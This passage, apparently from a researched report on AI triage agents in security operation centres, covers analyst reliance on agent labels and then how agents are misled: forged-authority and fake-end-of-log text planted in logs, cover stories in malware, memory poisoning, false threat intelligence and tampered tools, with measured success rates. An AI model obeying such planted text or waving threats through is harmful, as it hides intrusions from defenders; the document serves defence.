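The trouble is that analysts' changes nearly all made the Companion's drafts less severe. Analysts lowered its verdict on 34 tickets and raised it on two. They also removed its recommended action on 34 tickets (a slightly different set) and never added or strengthened one. They closed all 38 tickets the Companion had drafted as benign with that verdict unchanged.

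All 38 may have been harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated them. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who had used the Companion were not independent judges of its accuracy, and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. Even if all 38 labels were right, the true error rate on benign drafts could still be as high as about 8%. The study shows that these analysts would dispute the Companion's label when it raised an alarm, but it has no evidence on whether they would notice a threat that the Companion had missed. In Bono's trial, seeing the agent's label did the most harm when the email was a threat that the agent had labelled benign.

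In 26 tickets, analysts changed the Companion's label from uncertain to benign and deleted its stated doubt before filing the report. Fifteen of these came from one detection rule, which fires when a computer connects to a particular kind of Cloudflare tunnel, a service that lets people reach a machine from outside its network. University students often set up these tunnels. The analysts knew this, and the researchers attributed the Companion's uncertainty to its lack of that local knowledge. That is probably right for most of the fifteen, but the researchers' sample alert for this rule also warns that a known attack group uses the same tunnels. An analyst who closes such alerts because students usually cause them will almost always be right, but will miss an attacker who triggers the same rule. With the doubt deleted, a later investigator of that ticket would not see that the evidence had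 been inconclusive.

Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday, in their review *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, recommend that a tool disclose its past reliability and its confidence in each recommendation. The university tickets suggest that disclosure alone will have little effect. The Companion gave no firm verdict on 40 tickets, and most of their final records didn't mention the uncertainty.

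### Screenshots and the feeling of having checked

The analysts came to accept the Companion's results because it began to supply screenshots. At first, it reported its lookups correctly but only as text. The analysts were used to attaching screenshots as evidence, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. In the first four weeks they brought it three tickets. On 28 May the researchers added software that took a screenshot of each page the Companion consulted. The Companion's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Analysts kept all of the screenshots on 78 of the 105 later tickets and some of them on another 17.

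They had good reason to prefer images, because a text-only model can invent a lookup result but cannot forge a picture that separate software has taken of the source. This fits a wider finding, summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

Still, a screenshot proves only what the page looked like. It doesn't help if the agent searched in the wrong place, which was the main way agents failed in ALERT-BENCH. In the invented payroll case, a genuine screenshot of the clerk's calendar would have shown the cancelled trip and made the analyst surer of the wrong answer. The evidence that mattered was in the sign-in log, and a report with the calendar screenshot would have given the analyst no reason to open it.

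The university figures also suggest that analysts may accept more of a draft even when the investigation behind it is no better. The researchers measured how much of each draft's wording reached the closing report. The median was 69.8% with the Companion's original instructions, 94.2% with a revised version that changed only the report's layout, and 98.2% with instructions that analysts had written themselves. The groups were small and the analysts picked their own tickets, so the layout may not account for the whole difference. Banstola and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the tool fits its users better, but people may also accept a report more readily when it looks like one they would have written.

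Toward the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The tool had no official approval and analysts used it at their own risk, which the researchers think encouraged caution. They think analysts' trust may change if managers formally adopt such a system, and it seems unlikely to fall.

### When accepting the label is reasonable

An analyst can accept nearly every label without over-relying on the agent, and Bono's trial gives enough numbers to work out when. If the agent labels 100 emails benign and 5 of them are threats, an analyst who reads them as well as the unaided group did would judge about 4 of the threats malicious, but also about 33 of the 95 harmless emails. The label would therefore be right about eight times out of nine when the analyst's own reading contradicts it. The trial awarded four points for spotting a threat and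 one for clearing a harmless email, so in those cases the analyst would have scored about twice as much by siding with the agent.

Checking labels is worthwhile for the organisation once a missed threat does more than eight times as much harm as a false alarm, and in most SOCs it surely does. But each check takes the analyst's time immediately, and a manager can see how many tickets each person closed. The harm from a missed break-in appears weeks later and falls on the organisation, and perhaps nobody ever traces it to the person who approved the label. Skipping the check can therefore be rational for the analyst even when it is bad for the organisation.

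The same arithmetic shows why a vague instruction to look harder achieves so little. If one closure in 4,900 is a threat, as in the invented team, an analyst with that level of skill who overrode a label on a general impression would be right about once in 2,000 times. Overriding is justified only when the analyst has found strong evidence. The unfamiliar device in the payroll clerk's sign-in log was strong evidence, and finding it would have taken a minute.

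Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, treat the habit of accepting labels unchecked as a cognitive bias that can wear away analysts' skills, and they want experienced people to stay at the centre of the work. They recommend choosing what to automate by task and by process, appraising how well the automation performs, and training analysts to use it. The appraisal matters most for rationality, because analysts who have never seen their agent's error rates for each type of alert cannot know how much trust is justified, however conscientious they are.

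Many analysts would also prefer not to do this kind of reviewing. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling and had little desire for anything in between. Approving an agent's labels is in between, and a large share of teams now work this way. The survey measured preferences rather than behaviour, but people are likely to do a job badly when they dislike it, have a queue waiting and find almost no mistakes. Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually, which might make analysts more willing to accept it but wouldn't necessarily make them check its labels carefully.

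### Distrusting a good agent

Analysts also miss attacks when they trust labels too little, which researchers call disuse. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are often the cause. One SOC manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. After enough of these alarms, analysts have good reason to expect the next one to be false.

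Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how false alarms affect people who sort intrusion alerts. The group whose alerts were mostly false worked more slowly and with lower precision than the group whose alerts were half false. Precision is the share of alerts judged malicious that really are, and it tends to fall when there are fewer real threats, even if people judge just as well. The slowdown is therefore the more informative result, and it matters because a slower analyst leaves more of the queue unread.

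Bono's trial contains a direct measure of disuse. When the agent correctly labelled a threat malicious, analysts who could see the label still called the email harmless 12% of the time. The agent by itself had recognised every threat in the collection. If the invented team's analysts dismissed correct malicious labels at that rate, they would throw away about 6 of the 48 threats the agent catches each month, three times as many as the 2 it misses. Real analysts might do better on their own organisation's alerts, with more time than the trial allowed. But a team that worries only about blind trust could easily overlook the larger leak. (Analysts in the unaided group missed 18% of the same threats, so the label was not making matters worse.)

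Most of the practitioners interviewed wanted models to lean toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would reduce missed threats only as long as people kept taking the alarms seriously. Sellers, however, have an incentive to keep false alarms low. Tilbury and Flowerday observe in their review that automated tools compete on low false-positive rates because their purpose is to reduce the number of alerts. The quiet agent in the invented comparison would be pleasant to work with because it raised only ten false alarms a month, but it missed half the threats.

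Managers often watch how often analysts agree with the agent, but they can't tell from that rate whether analysts trust it too much or too little. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the labels agreed with about 83% of them, counting both right and wrong labels. An analyst who overturned one label in six at random would also agree about 83% of the time, but would accept about 83% of the false benign labels, compared with 46% in the trial.

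## How an agent is compromised and made to mislabel threats

In the invented payroll case, the intruder was lucky that the clerk's calendar still listed a cancelled trip, which led the agent to take the foreign sign-in for hers. An intruder who knew that the agent checks calendars could have caused the same mistake by sending her an invitation to a meeting in that country, since many calendars show invitations before anyone accepts them. In 2025, researchers used calendar invitations to slip instructions to an AI assistant, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*.

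An agent is compromised when an attacker can influence its labels through what it reads, remembers, runs on or has access to. That influence may affect a single alert or last for months.

### Why lasting influence is the worst case

The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed many attack alerts, even though nobody had tried to mislead them. A shadow trial can measure the mistakes an agent makes on its own, and an intruder usually can't rely on them.

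False evidence, such as the invitation, can also deceive a sound agent about one alert. The agent judges the next alert afresh, so the attacker has to repeat the deception each time, leaving more false evidence for somebody to find.

An attacker gains lasting influence by planting a falsehood in something the agent reuses across alerts, such as its memory, tools or instructions. The attacker only has to do this once, and the agent can then mislabel that attacker's activity while staying accurate on everything else.

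Suppose the invented team's agent would normally catch 48 threats in a month, but it now labels three of them benign because they are an intruder's activity. Its accuracy falls from 97.99% to 97.96%, and the team can't detect even that drop because it doesn't know about the three threats. If the team learns of the agent's two ordinary misses, it calculates that the agent caught 45 of 47 threats, or 95.7%, compared with 96% before. Re-investigating a random 300 of the month's closed alerts would have only about a 9% chance of including one of the three.

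The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by cyber-security agencies from five countries, compares a compromised agent to an insider who uses legitimate access to disable defences "while appearing to function normally".

### Text planted in logs

The easiest way to influence an agent is to put text in the logs it reads. Many log fields record whatever a visitor sends, including the requested URL, browser name and attempted username. An attacker can fill them in without an account, as long as the server accepts traffic from the internet. The attacker can use these fields for prompt injection, which is placing text in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

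In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well text planted in logs misleads a model acting as a SOC analyst. They generated 200 artificial logs for each condition, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and 80 were harmless. They then added the planted text to one field of every malicious log. The model, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was asked either to label the log, summarise it or recommend a response.

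The planted text came in four kinds: a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions, a command disguised as encoded data, a fake message from the SOC's own administrators saying they had cleared the activity, and a fake end of the log followed by a finished verdict. Pandey and Bhujang tested each kind on each job under four set-ups, for a total of 48 conditions.

In the undefended set-up, the model received the fields as plain text. The simplest defence put each field inside tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two defences kept the tags, and one also filtered out suspicious phrases beforehand while the other restricted the answer to a fixed form.

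Neither blunt commands nor fake encoding ever led the model to label a malicious log as benign. The table shows how often the other two kinds did.

| Job and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, fake end of log | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
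| Summary, fake end of log | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, fake end of log | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all 12 attack and job pairs | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The summaries are the most worrying result. With a fake end of log and no defence, 96% of them left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but none explicitly called it benign. A team searching the agent's output for wrong "benign" verdicts would therefore have found nothing. An analyst who reads the summary instead of the log would not learn that there was an attack to check.

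The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked and that a real attacker would drop. Forged authority still got a third of the malicious logs labelled benign when the defence fixed the form of the answer. Tags alone protected the labels better than either of the more elaborate defences. Pandey and Bhujang explain that fixing the form of the answer comes too late, since the model has already read the false claim.

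Even an imperfect defence helps against an intruder who has to deceive the agent repeatedly. If an intrusion raises three alerts and each contains a forged claim of authority, an intruder with a 68% success rate would hide all three about 31% of the time. At 15%, that would happen about once in 300 intrusions. This assumes the three outcomes are independent, which favours the defender, because a model that accepts a claim once will probably accept similar wording again.

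The 68% figure is a poor forecast for any current product, because the experiment used one old model, invented logs and no tools, and gave the attacker only one try. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier research, which predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92% of the time on undefended labelling, but the real rate was zero. Figures for current models may also become outdated quickly.

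### Newer models and agents with tools

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler deception on stronger models. To each malicious Windows program, they added a block of text that never runs and doesn't change what the program does. Without giving any commands, the text presents the program as part of a real security product and explains its suspicious features, such as screen capture, as normal for that kind of product.

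Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, had recognised 35 of the 50 programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it called 30 of those 35 benign. Blunt commands changed none of its verdicts to benign.

Two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, never called a program benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 programs as less than malicious, and Claude rated 15 that way. The researchers chose the 35 by Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models might have rated some of them below malicious even without the cover story. Still, a downgrade from malicious to suspicious can push an alert down the queue, which may be enough for an intruder to succeed.

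When Choi and colleagues then told Gemini to treat text inside a file as an unproven claim, it called 15 of the 35 files benign, down from 29. They conclude that ordinary software should check the claims first, for example by verifying the digital signature and comparing the claimed maker with the name on its certificate, and then show the model each claim marked as verified, unverified or contradicted. This is a better defence than asking a model to be sceptical, but it fails when the attacker has compromised the real maker, as with the 3CX phone app, where the malicious code had a valid signature.

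In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in 32 cloud logs and reports, disguising many as repair instructions. Shah gave eight models tools for reading the logs and running commands, ran each case five times, and stopped the models' commands before they took effect. The study measured commands rather than threat labels, so its rates don't carry over directly to triage.

When the instructions allowed repairs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command exactly in 86% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When Shah told the agents only to investigate and report, Llama's rate fell to 30% and every other model's was below 2%. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of harmless control trials when allowed to make repairs, so the planted command doesn't account for all of its unsafe behavior.

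Forged authority worked here too. GPT-4o resisted a blatant command in all five trials, but it obeyed every time it was given one that cited a made-up company procedure. Noticing the planted text didn't always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 flagged it in 115 of 160 trials, but in 31 trials it ran some other dangerous command.

Cloud providers sell scanners meant to catch prompt injection before a model reads it. Microsoft's caught one of Shah's 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though the scanners detected the same texts once he removed the log formatting around them. A team should therefore test a scanner on its own log formats before relying on it.

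Planted text can target an agent's other actions as well as its labels. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition organised around 41 scenarios. In one, the text tells an email-sorting agent to mark an important message as read. In a SOC, the equivalent would be an alert that leaves the queue without anybody seeing a verdict.

### Text aimed at AI tools in real attacks

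Attackers already put text in malware to mislead the AI systems that read it. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes 84 samples from four families of malware that Cisco's Talos research team collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, a script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer, began with a comment telling AI systems that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four attackers.

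In Talos's tests, the best techniques pushed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman points out that such text has to be readable, so defenders can always search for it. Searching works for comments addressed to an AI, but it is less useful against a cover story like the one in *ALIBI*, which reads like product documentation and contains no telltale phrase.

In the Hades campaign of June 2026, attackers infected Python packages used in biology research. The malware began with a block of text aimed at AI scanners. *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* (SC Media) reports that the security company Socket found requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons in the text, probably meant to make the model refuse to continue. StepSecurity, another security company, describes an instruction to report the package as verified and clean. The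 text may have contained both, since *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis that mentions fake instructions alongside the forbidden content. Conventional detection rules still caught the malware.

According to StepSecurity, when the Hades malware ran inside a project's automated build system, it could also publish infected versions with valid signatures showing that they came from that system. These versions would have passed the signature checks that Choi and colleagues recommend.

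In Ukraine, a Russia-aligned group used malware designed to make AI tools refuse to analyze it. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found a request for help with nuclear weapons in a script that installs the malware. A refusal is dangerous only if the system around the agent treats a missing answer as a reason to close the alert. The security team should set that system to pass any refusal, error or unfinished analysis to a person. This adds little work while refusals are rare, but an attacker who causes many of them can fill the analysts' queue.

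In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, found scripts containing thousands of lines of notices assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. For *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), Cloudflare researchers added such notices to 100 malicious or abusive scripts and tested seven models on them in 18,400 calls. As few as 20 notices cut one cheap model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. But when comments filled more than a quarter of a file, detection rose to 99%.

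Across the models, detection fell from a 67% baseline to its lowest rate, 53%, when the notices made up less than 1% of the file. File size may explain part of that drop, because a few notices make up such a small share only in a large file. The models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without notices. An attacker may therefore do better by hiding malicious code in a large, legitimate library than by adding notices. A triage agent should label a file uncertain if the file is too large for it to read properly.

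Attackers hide large amounts of harmless text in phishing emails, hoping that an AI filter will judge the message by that text. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails that contained a shoe company's newsletter, or an entire romance novel, in type too small for people to see. Luke Wescott of Sublime Security, which found the emails, said, "We did not see it work".

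*Poisoned Typeface* (Paz) describes a demonstration web page whose custom font showed visitors instructions that would give an attacker control of their computer, while the underlying text was video-game fan fiction. In December 2025, eleven AI assistants read the underlying text and called the page safe. An agent that checks links or emails should compare the raw text with an image of the page as a person sees it. This catches the mismatch, but the image also gives the agent more attacker-written material to read.

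These incidents show that attackers try to deceive AI security tools, but none is a confirmed case of a SOC's agent closing a real alert because of planted text. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, since the alert would look like any other closed one. The planted text would still be in the log, file or email for as long as the organisation kept it.

### Corrupted memory and feedback

Some agents keep notes between alerts or learn from analysts' verdicts. This is useful because the notes can hold local knowledge that benchmarks lack, but it also means one deception can affect how the agent labels later alerts. An attacker can either plant text that causes the agent to save a false note or trigger a few harmless-looking alerts that analysts will close as routine. The agent then labels similar activity benign because its memory records such activity as normal.

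Suppose the invented agent's memory contains a note that sign-ins through a certain VPN service belong to travelling staff. The note removes five of the agent's 29 monthly false alarms on unusual sign-ins, but also makes the agent miss one real intruder it would otherwise have caught. Its total errors fall from 201 to 197. Since the agent is more accurate and analysts get fewer pointless alerts, nobody has a reason to look for the note.

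Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft found 31 companies in February 2026 hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons so that users' assistants would remember their brands. This shows that companies have already tried to manipulate AI memory, but they targeted general assistants, not SOC agents.

The note itself is the trace, if the system keeps it with its date and the alert that produced it. In the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, the agents could add to the record of an investigation but never overwrite it, and a team can require long-term memory to work the same way. Notes should also expire, and a person should approve any note that could close future alerts. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, warns that some teams let agents change rules, labels and alert routing directly, and that dozens of small changes can alter what gets detected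 without the review a firewall change would get.

The university analysts in the previous section closed all 38 tickets that their agent had drafted as benign and changed none of the verdicts. An agent that learns from approvals like those is learning from its own earlier labels as if analysts had independently confirmed them. Only verdicts that an analyst reached from the original logs should count as feedback, although this leaves the agent much less to learn from.

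### False threat intelligence

Agents consult threat intelligence (shared information about attackers, such as lists of dangerous addresses and files) and search the web. To exploit this, an attacker has to get false information into a source that the agent trusts, for example by reporting a malicious address as safe or publishing a page that describes a harmful program as a normal tool. Agents at every organisation that uses the source then mislabel alerts involving that address or program.

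This route has the least evidence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says an attacker only needs to place content where an agent will look, such as in a web page, a database record or a reply from other software. It cites benchmarks in which planted content succeeded more than 60% of the time, but these tested agents on general tasks, not with threat feeds.

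The agent's report will look well supported because it shows a real lookup and the result it returned. A team should save a copy of the result as the agent received it, because an attacker who falsified the entry can correct it afterwards. The team should also bar the agent from closing an alert on a good reputation alone. Requiring two sources protects less than it seems to, since feeds often reuse one another's data.

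### Stolen credentials and tampered tools

An attacker who steals the agent's password or access key can close any alert the agent has permission to close, without having to deceive the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that keys are easiest to steal when organisations share them among several agents, store them carelessly or never change them. Patel adds that trial projects often give an agent broad access that nobody later removes.

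When a thief closes tickets with the agent's stolen key, the log records each closure under the agent's name, as usual. But it may not show the searches and model reasoning that should have come first. Comparing closures with investigation records will expose a thief who only closes tickets. Short-lived keys that work from only one machine limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but they don't stop an intruder who has taken over that machine. The account's permissions, which are decided separately, determine the most damage an intruder can do.

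Tampering with a tool changes the labels that depend on it. If an attacker makes the device lookup report every device as familiar, the agent will clear suspicious sign-ins, and its explanation will accurately describe the false evidence. Tools can also return instructions to the model, and the agencies note that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, even misleading ones. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) documents a real attack of this type on programmers, in which malicious software packages with names close to popular ones installed a hostile tool server and connected it to AI coding assistants.

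An attacker can sometimes get a threat mislabeled just by making a tool return nothing. Someone who controls a computer can often stop it from sending logs, and many agents in ALERT-BENCH took an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test deliberately silenced logs, but they would probably mislead such agents.

A silenced source at least leaves a gap that a fixed rule can detect. The agent should receive that gap as a finding, such as "this computer has sent nothing since 1:50 a.m.", rather than as an empty result, and it should not be able to close an alert because data is missing. To protect the agent's tools, a team can approve each one, lock its version and review changes before installing them. These steps keep out unknown tools, but a trusted supplier could still ship a bad version.

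### Changed instructions, models and vendor updates

The agent's instructions, or prompt, affect every label it gives. An attacker with permission to edit the prompt can add an exception, such as treating a particular server's activity as approved testing. A careless employee can do the same by accident. The change is easy to find if the team keeps the prompt in a version-control system, which records every edit and who made it, but it may leave no trace if the prompt is in a settings page that anyone on the team can edit.

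A single vendor update can change an agent's prompt, tools and model for every customer. To tamper with an update, an attacker has to get into the vendor's release process, which is much harder than planting text in a log but reaches far more victims. Shah cites a 2025 case in which an attacker slipped a prompt into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer. The prompt told the assistant to delete cloud storage, shut down servers and remove user accounts. That attack was conspicuous because it was destructive, but a change that made a triage agent ignore one attacker would cause no visible damage.

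Teams should require a second person to approve edits to the prompt, ask vendors for notice and a version number for each change, and rerun the agent on a fixed set of past alerts before accepting a change. The rerun is a good way to find out whether the agent has become worse in general, but it would miss an exception written for a single intruder unless the test set happened to include that intruder's activity.

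## Finding where one wrong label would pass every other check

No test of the agent will find every exception that an intruder might slip into its instructions, so a team also has to know which other checks would catch an intruder the agent missed. A check is independent if it would still work when the agent, its data and its model were all wrong. A SOC can easily have fewer independent checks than its staff believe, and they can count them by drawing a dependence map.

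### Following one benign label

A security team can trace the effects of one wrong label by starting with a single attack, preferably one the organisation has suffered. The team writes down the first alert the attack raised and assumes that the agent labelled it benign. They then list every person, record and program that receives the label or anything derived from it, until nothing further depends on it. Next, they add the checks that might catch the attack by another route. For each entry, they record what data it reads, which model it uses, who else could have written that data, and whether it would raise the alarm before the damage was done.

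The table does this for the invented payroll intrusion, in which the agent took a foreign sign-in for a clerk's cancelled trip.

| What follows the label, or might catch the intruder | What it takes from the agent | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert queue | The alert's status, now closed | No |
| Case summary | The agent's account of the trip | No |
| Analyst's approval | The case summary | Only if the analyst opens the sign-in log |
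| Shift report | Counts of open and closed alerts | No |
| Tuning of detection rules | The closure, as evidence of a false alarm | No, and the next intruder may raise no alert |
| Agent's memory | A note that the clerk is travelling | No, and later alerts inherit the mistake |
| Accuracy figures | The label, counted as correct | No |
| Monthly threat hunt for mail forwarding | Nothing | Yes, but perhaps after payday |
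| Phone call to staff whose bank details change | Nothing | Yes, in time, but this company makes no such call |
| Complaints about missing wages | Nothing | Yes, after payday |

No independent check at this company is sure to work in time, so the agent is a single point of failure for this attack. The cheapest fix is probably the phone call, which is the payroll office's responsibility and doesn't involve AI.

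The tuning of detection rules is easy to leave off the list. Engineers loosen or switch off rules that produce only false alarms. In the invented team's trial, the agent closed 1,969 of the 2,000 alerts for unusual sign-ins, including two real threats. If both missed threats came from the rule that compares countries, and the two threats the agent caught came from other rules, the country rule would appear never to have found a real threat, and an engineer could reasonably switch it off. The rule would then stay off even if the team replaced the agent.

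Separate detection tools don't provide separate checks if one agent judges all their alerts. The payroll intruder triggered three alerts, for a sign-in, a mail-forwarding change and a change of bank details, and the same agent closed all three. Endpoint alerts are a common way to learn of an attack, and if the agent triages those too, they also depend on its judgment.

The team should then go through the list again, this time assuming that a log is false or missing. Some entries will change. For example, a threat hunter who ignores the agent's verdicts but searches the same log platform still relies on the same data, and will find nothing if the intruder has stopped the mail system's records from arriving.

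Staff will probably be too generous if they fill in the last column from memory. Pulling twenty closed alerts of the same type can show which logs the reviewing analysts opened. If they opened none, the analyst's approval gets a "no".

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of threats. If their misses are independent, both miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% of threats. But suppose 30% of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a false calendar entry. Both then miss 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% of threats for that shared reason. Each also misses 3.5% independently, and those misses overlap on (3.5%)² ≈ 0.12% of threats. In total, both miss about 1.6% of threats, more than six times the figure for fully independent misses.

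Reliability engineers call the 30% the beta factor. The invented team faces 600 real threats a year, so the effect is easy to count.

| Reviewers, each missing 5% | Missed by all of them | Threats a year, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Two, no shared causes | 0.25% | 1.5 |
| Two, 10% of misses shared | 0.70% | 4 |
| Two, 30% of misses shared | 1.62% | 10 |
| Three, 30% of misses shared | 1.50% | 9 |
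| Any number, all misses shared | 5.00% | 30 |

Adding a third reviewer who is open to the same cause of error catches less than one more threat a year, while reducing the shared part from 30% to 10% catches five or six more.

An analyst who reads only the agent's summary belongs near the bottom row of the table, at least for threats that the agent omits or explains away. A second agent that reads the same poisoned log also belongs there if the planted text misleads both agents. A second agent that runs on the same model but gathers its own evidence belongs somewhere between the top and bottom rows, and its exact position has to be measured.

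### Whether a second AI model makes different mistakes

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a similar shared-cause failure in AI judges that decide whether another agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, should go ahead. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that were dangerous enough to block. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. In the formula above, that corresponds to a beta factor of about 46%, so the 30% assumed in the example is not pessimistic.

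Taking the second judge from another company didn't help much. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses nearly as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another. Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap came from some cases being harder for every judge. The cause hardly matters to a team mapping where a wrong label would go uncaught, since a threat that is hard for both reviewers gets past both.

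In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some items were open to argument, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

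Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Voting doesn't fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

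People seem to differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the large gap is a reason to prefer a person as the second reviewer, provided the person looks at the evidence.

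None of those studies used security alerts. The closest evidence comes from Tsegai and colleagues, who tested five ways of organising an agent, all running on GPT-4.1. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, their separate miss rates imply that all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts.

### A second model or a second source

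In the payroll case, a different model reading the same calendar would have found the same cancelled trip. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps for a second check to use another model, another data source, or both. An AI system proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing someone's access, and two checks by small verifier models, which often read out-of-date data, both had to approve. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that both checks approved.

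| Second check | Same data source | Separate data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals far more than changing the model did. When two different models read the same stale copy, they still approved 81.7% of the unsafe actions. Moving one of them to a separate source cut that to 7.3%. When every source was degraded, even different models on separate sources approved 41.4%.

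The very high rates partly reflect weak verifiers, which had about four billion parameters each. The data was also stale rather than hostile. In an outside test on financial tables, the advantage of a second source disappeared because the verifiers could barely do the task, so a second source helps only a reviewer who can interpret it. The ordering probably still holds for triage, because even a very capable model can't notice a false record if nothing it sees contradicts the record. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting checks that share a data source as one check, whatever models they use, and they should be counted the same way in a dependence map.

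### Agents that validate each other

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise cross-checking with "redundant agents that validate each other's outputs", but the evidence only partly supports this.

A separate reviewer seems to work better than an agent that reviews itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a finding that, across 14 open models, 64.5% of a model's own errors survived its self-check, although the models caught the same errors when they came from outside. In the AIDA system that Tsegai and colleagues built, the reviewing agents overturned 31 of the first agent's labels and were right every time. All 31 were false alarms, so this kind of validation saves analysts work. But the first agent also called seven attacks benign, and the reviewers let all seven stand. In the second recording, the first agent searched for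 a web address that appeared only once and found nothing but the original alert, and the other two agreed with it on that incomplete evidence.

One likely reason is that models check claims that something is safe less closely than claims that it is dangerous. *Trusting the Tool* tested this by having eleven model set-ups look for security holes in C and C++ functions, using notes from an analysis tool that were sometimes deliberately false. A false note that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that the check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, since the models tended to look for the check and find it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When it had to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances,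 which suggests that it had mostly been able to check the assurances but hadn't done so.

Showing the model those refutations raised its detection rate on new code with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify produced a larger gain at first, but that result did not replicate. A first agent's statement that "the clerk is travelling" is the same kind of assurance, so a second agent should start from the alert and the logs without seeing the first agent's label.

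The agencies' advice works better if the agents investigate separately and any one of them can send the alert to a person. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were flagged by at least one of the five GPT-4.1 approaches, while the best single approach caught 134. Together, the five also raised false alarms on 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate the invented team would get about 1,400 false alarms a month instead of 199, so it could handle this only for a few types of alert. Taking a majority vote loses the benefit, as the approach that did so over three runs caught 103 attacks.

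The same guidance also tells organisations to confirm critical points against multiple sources, and Zheng and colleagues' results favour that advice over adding agents.

### Fixed rules as the other check

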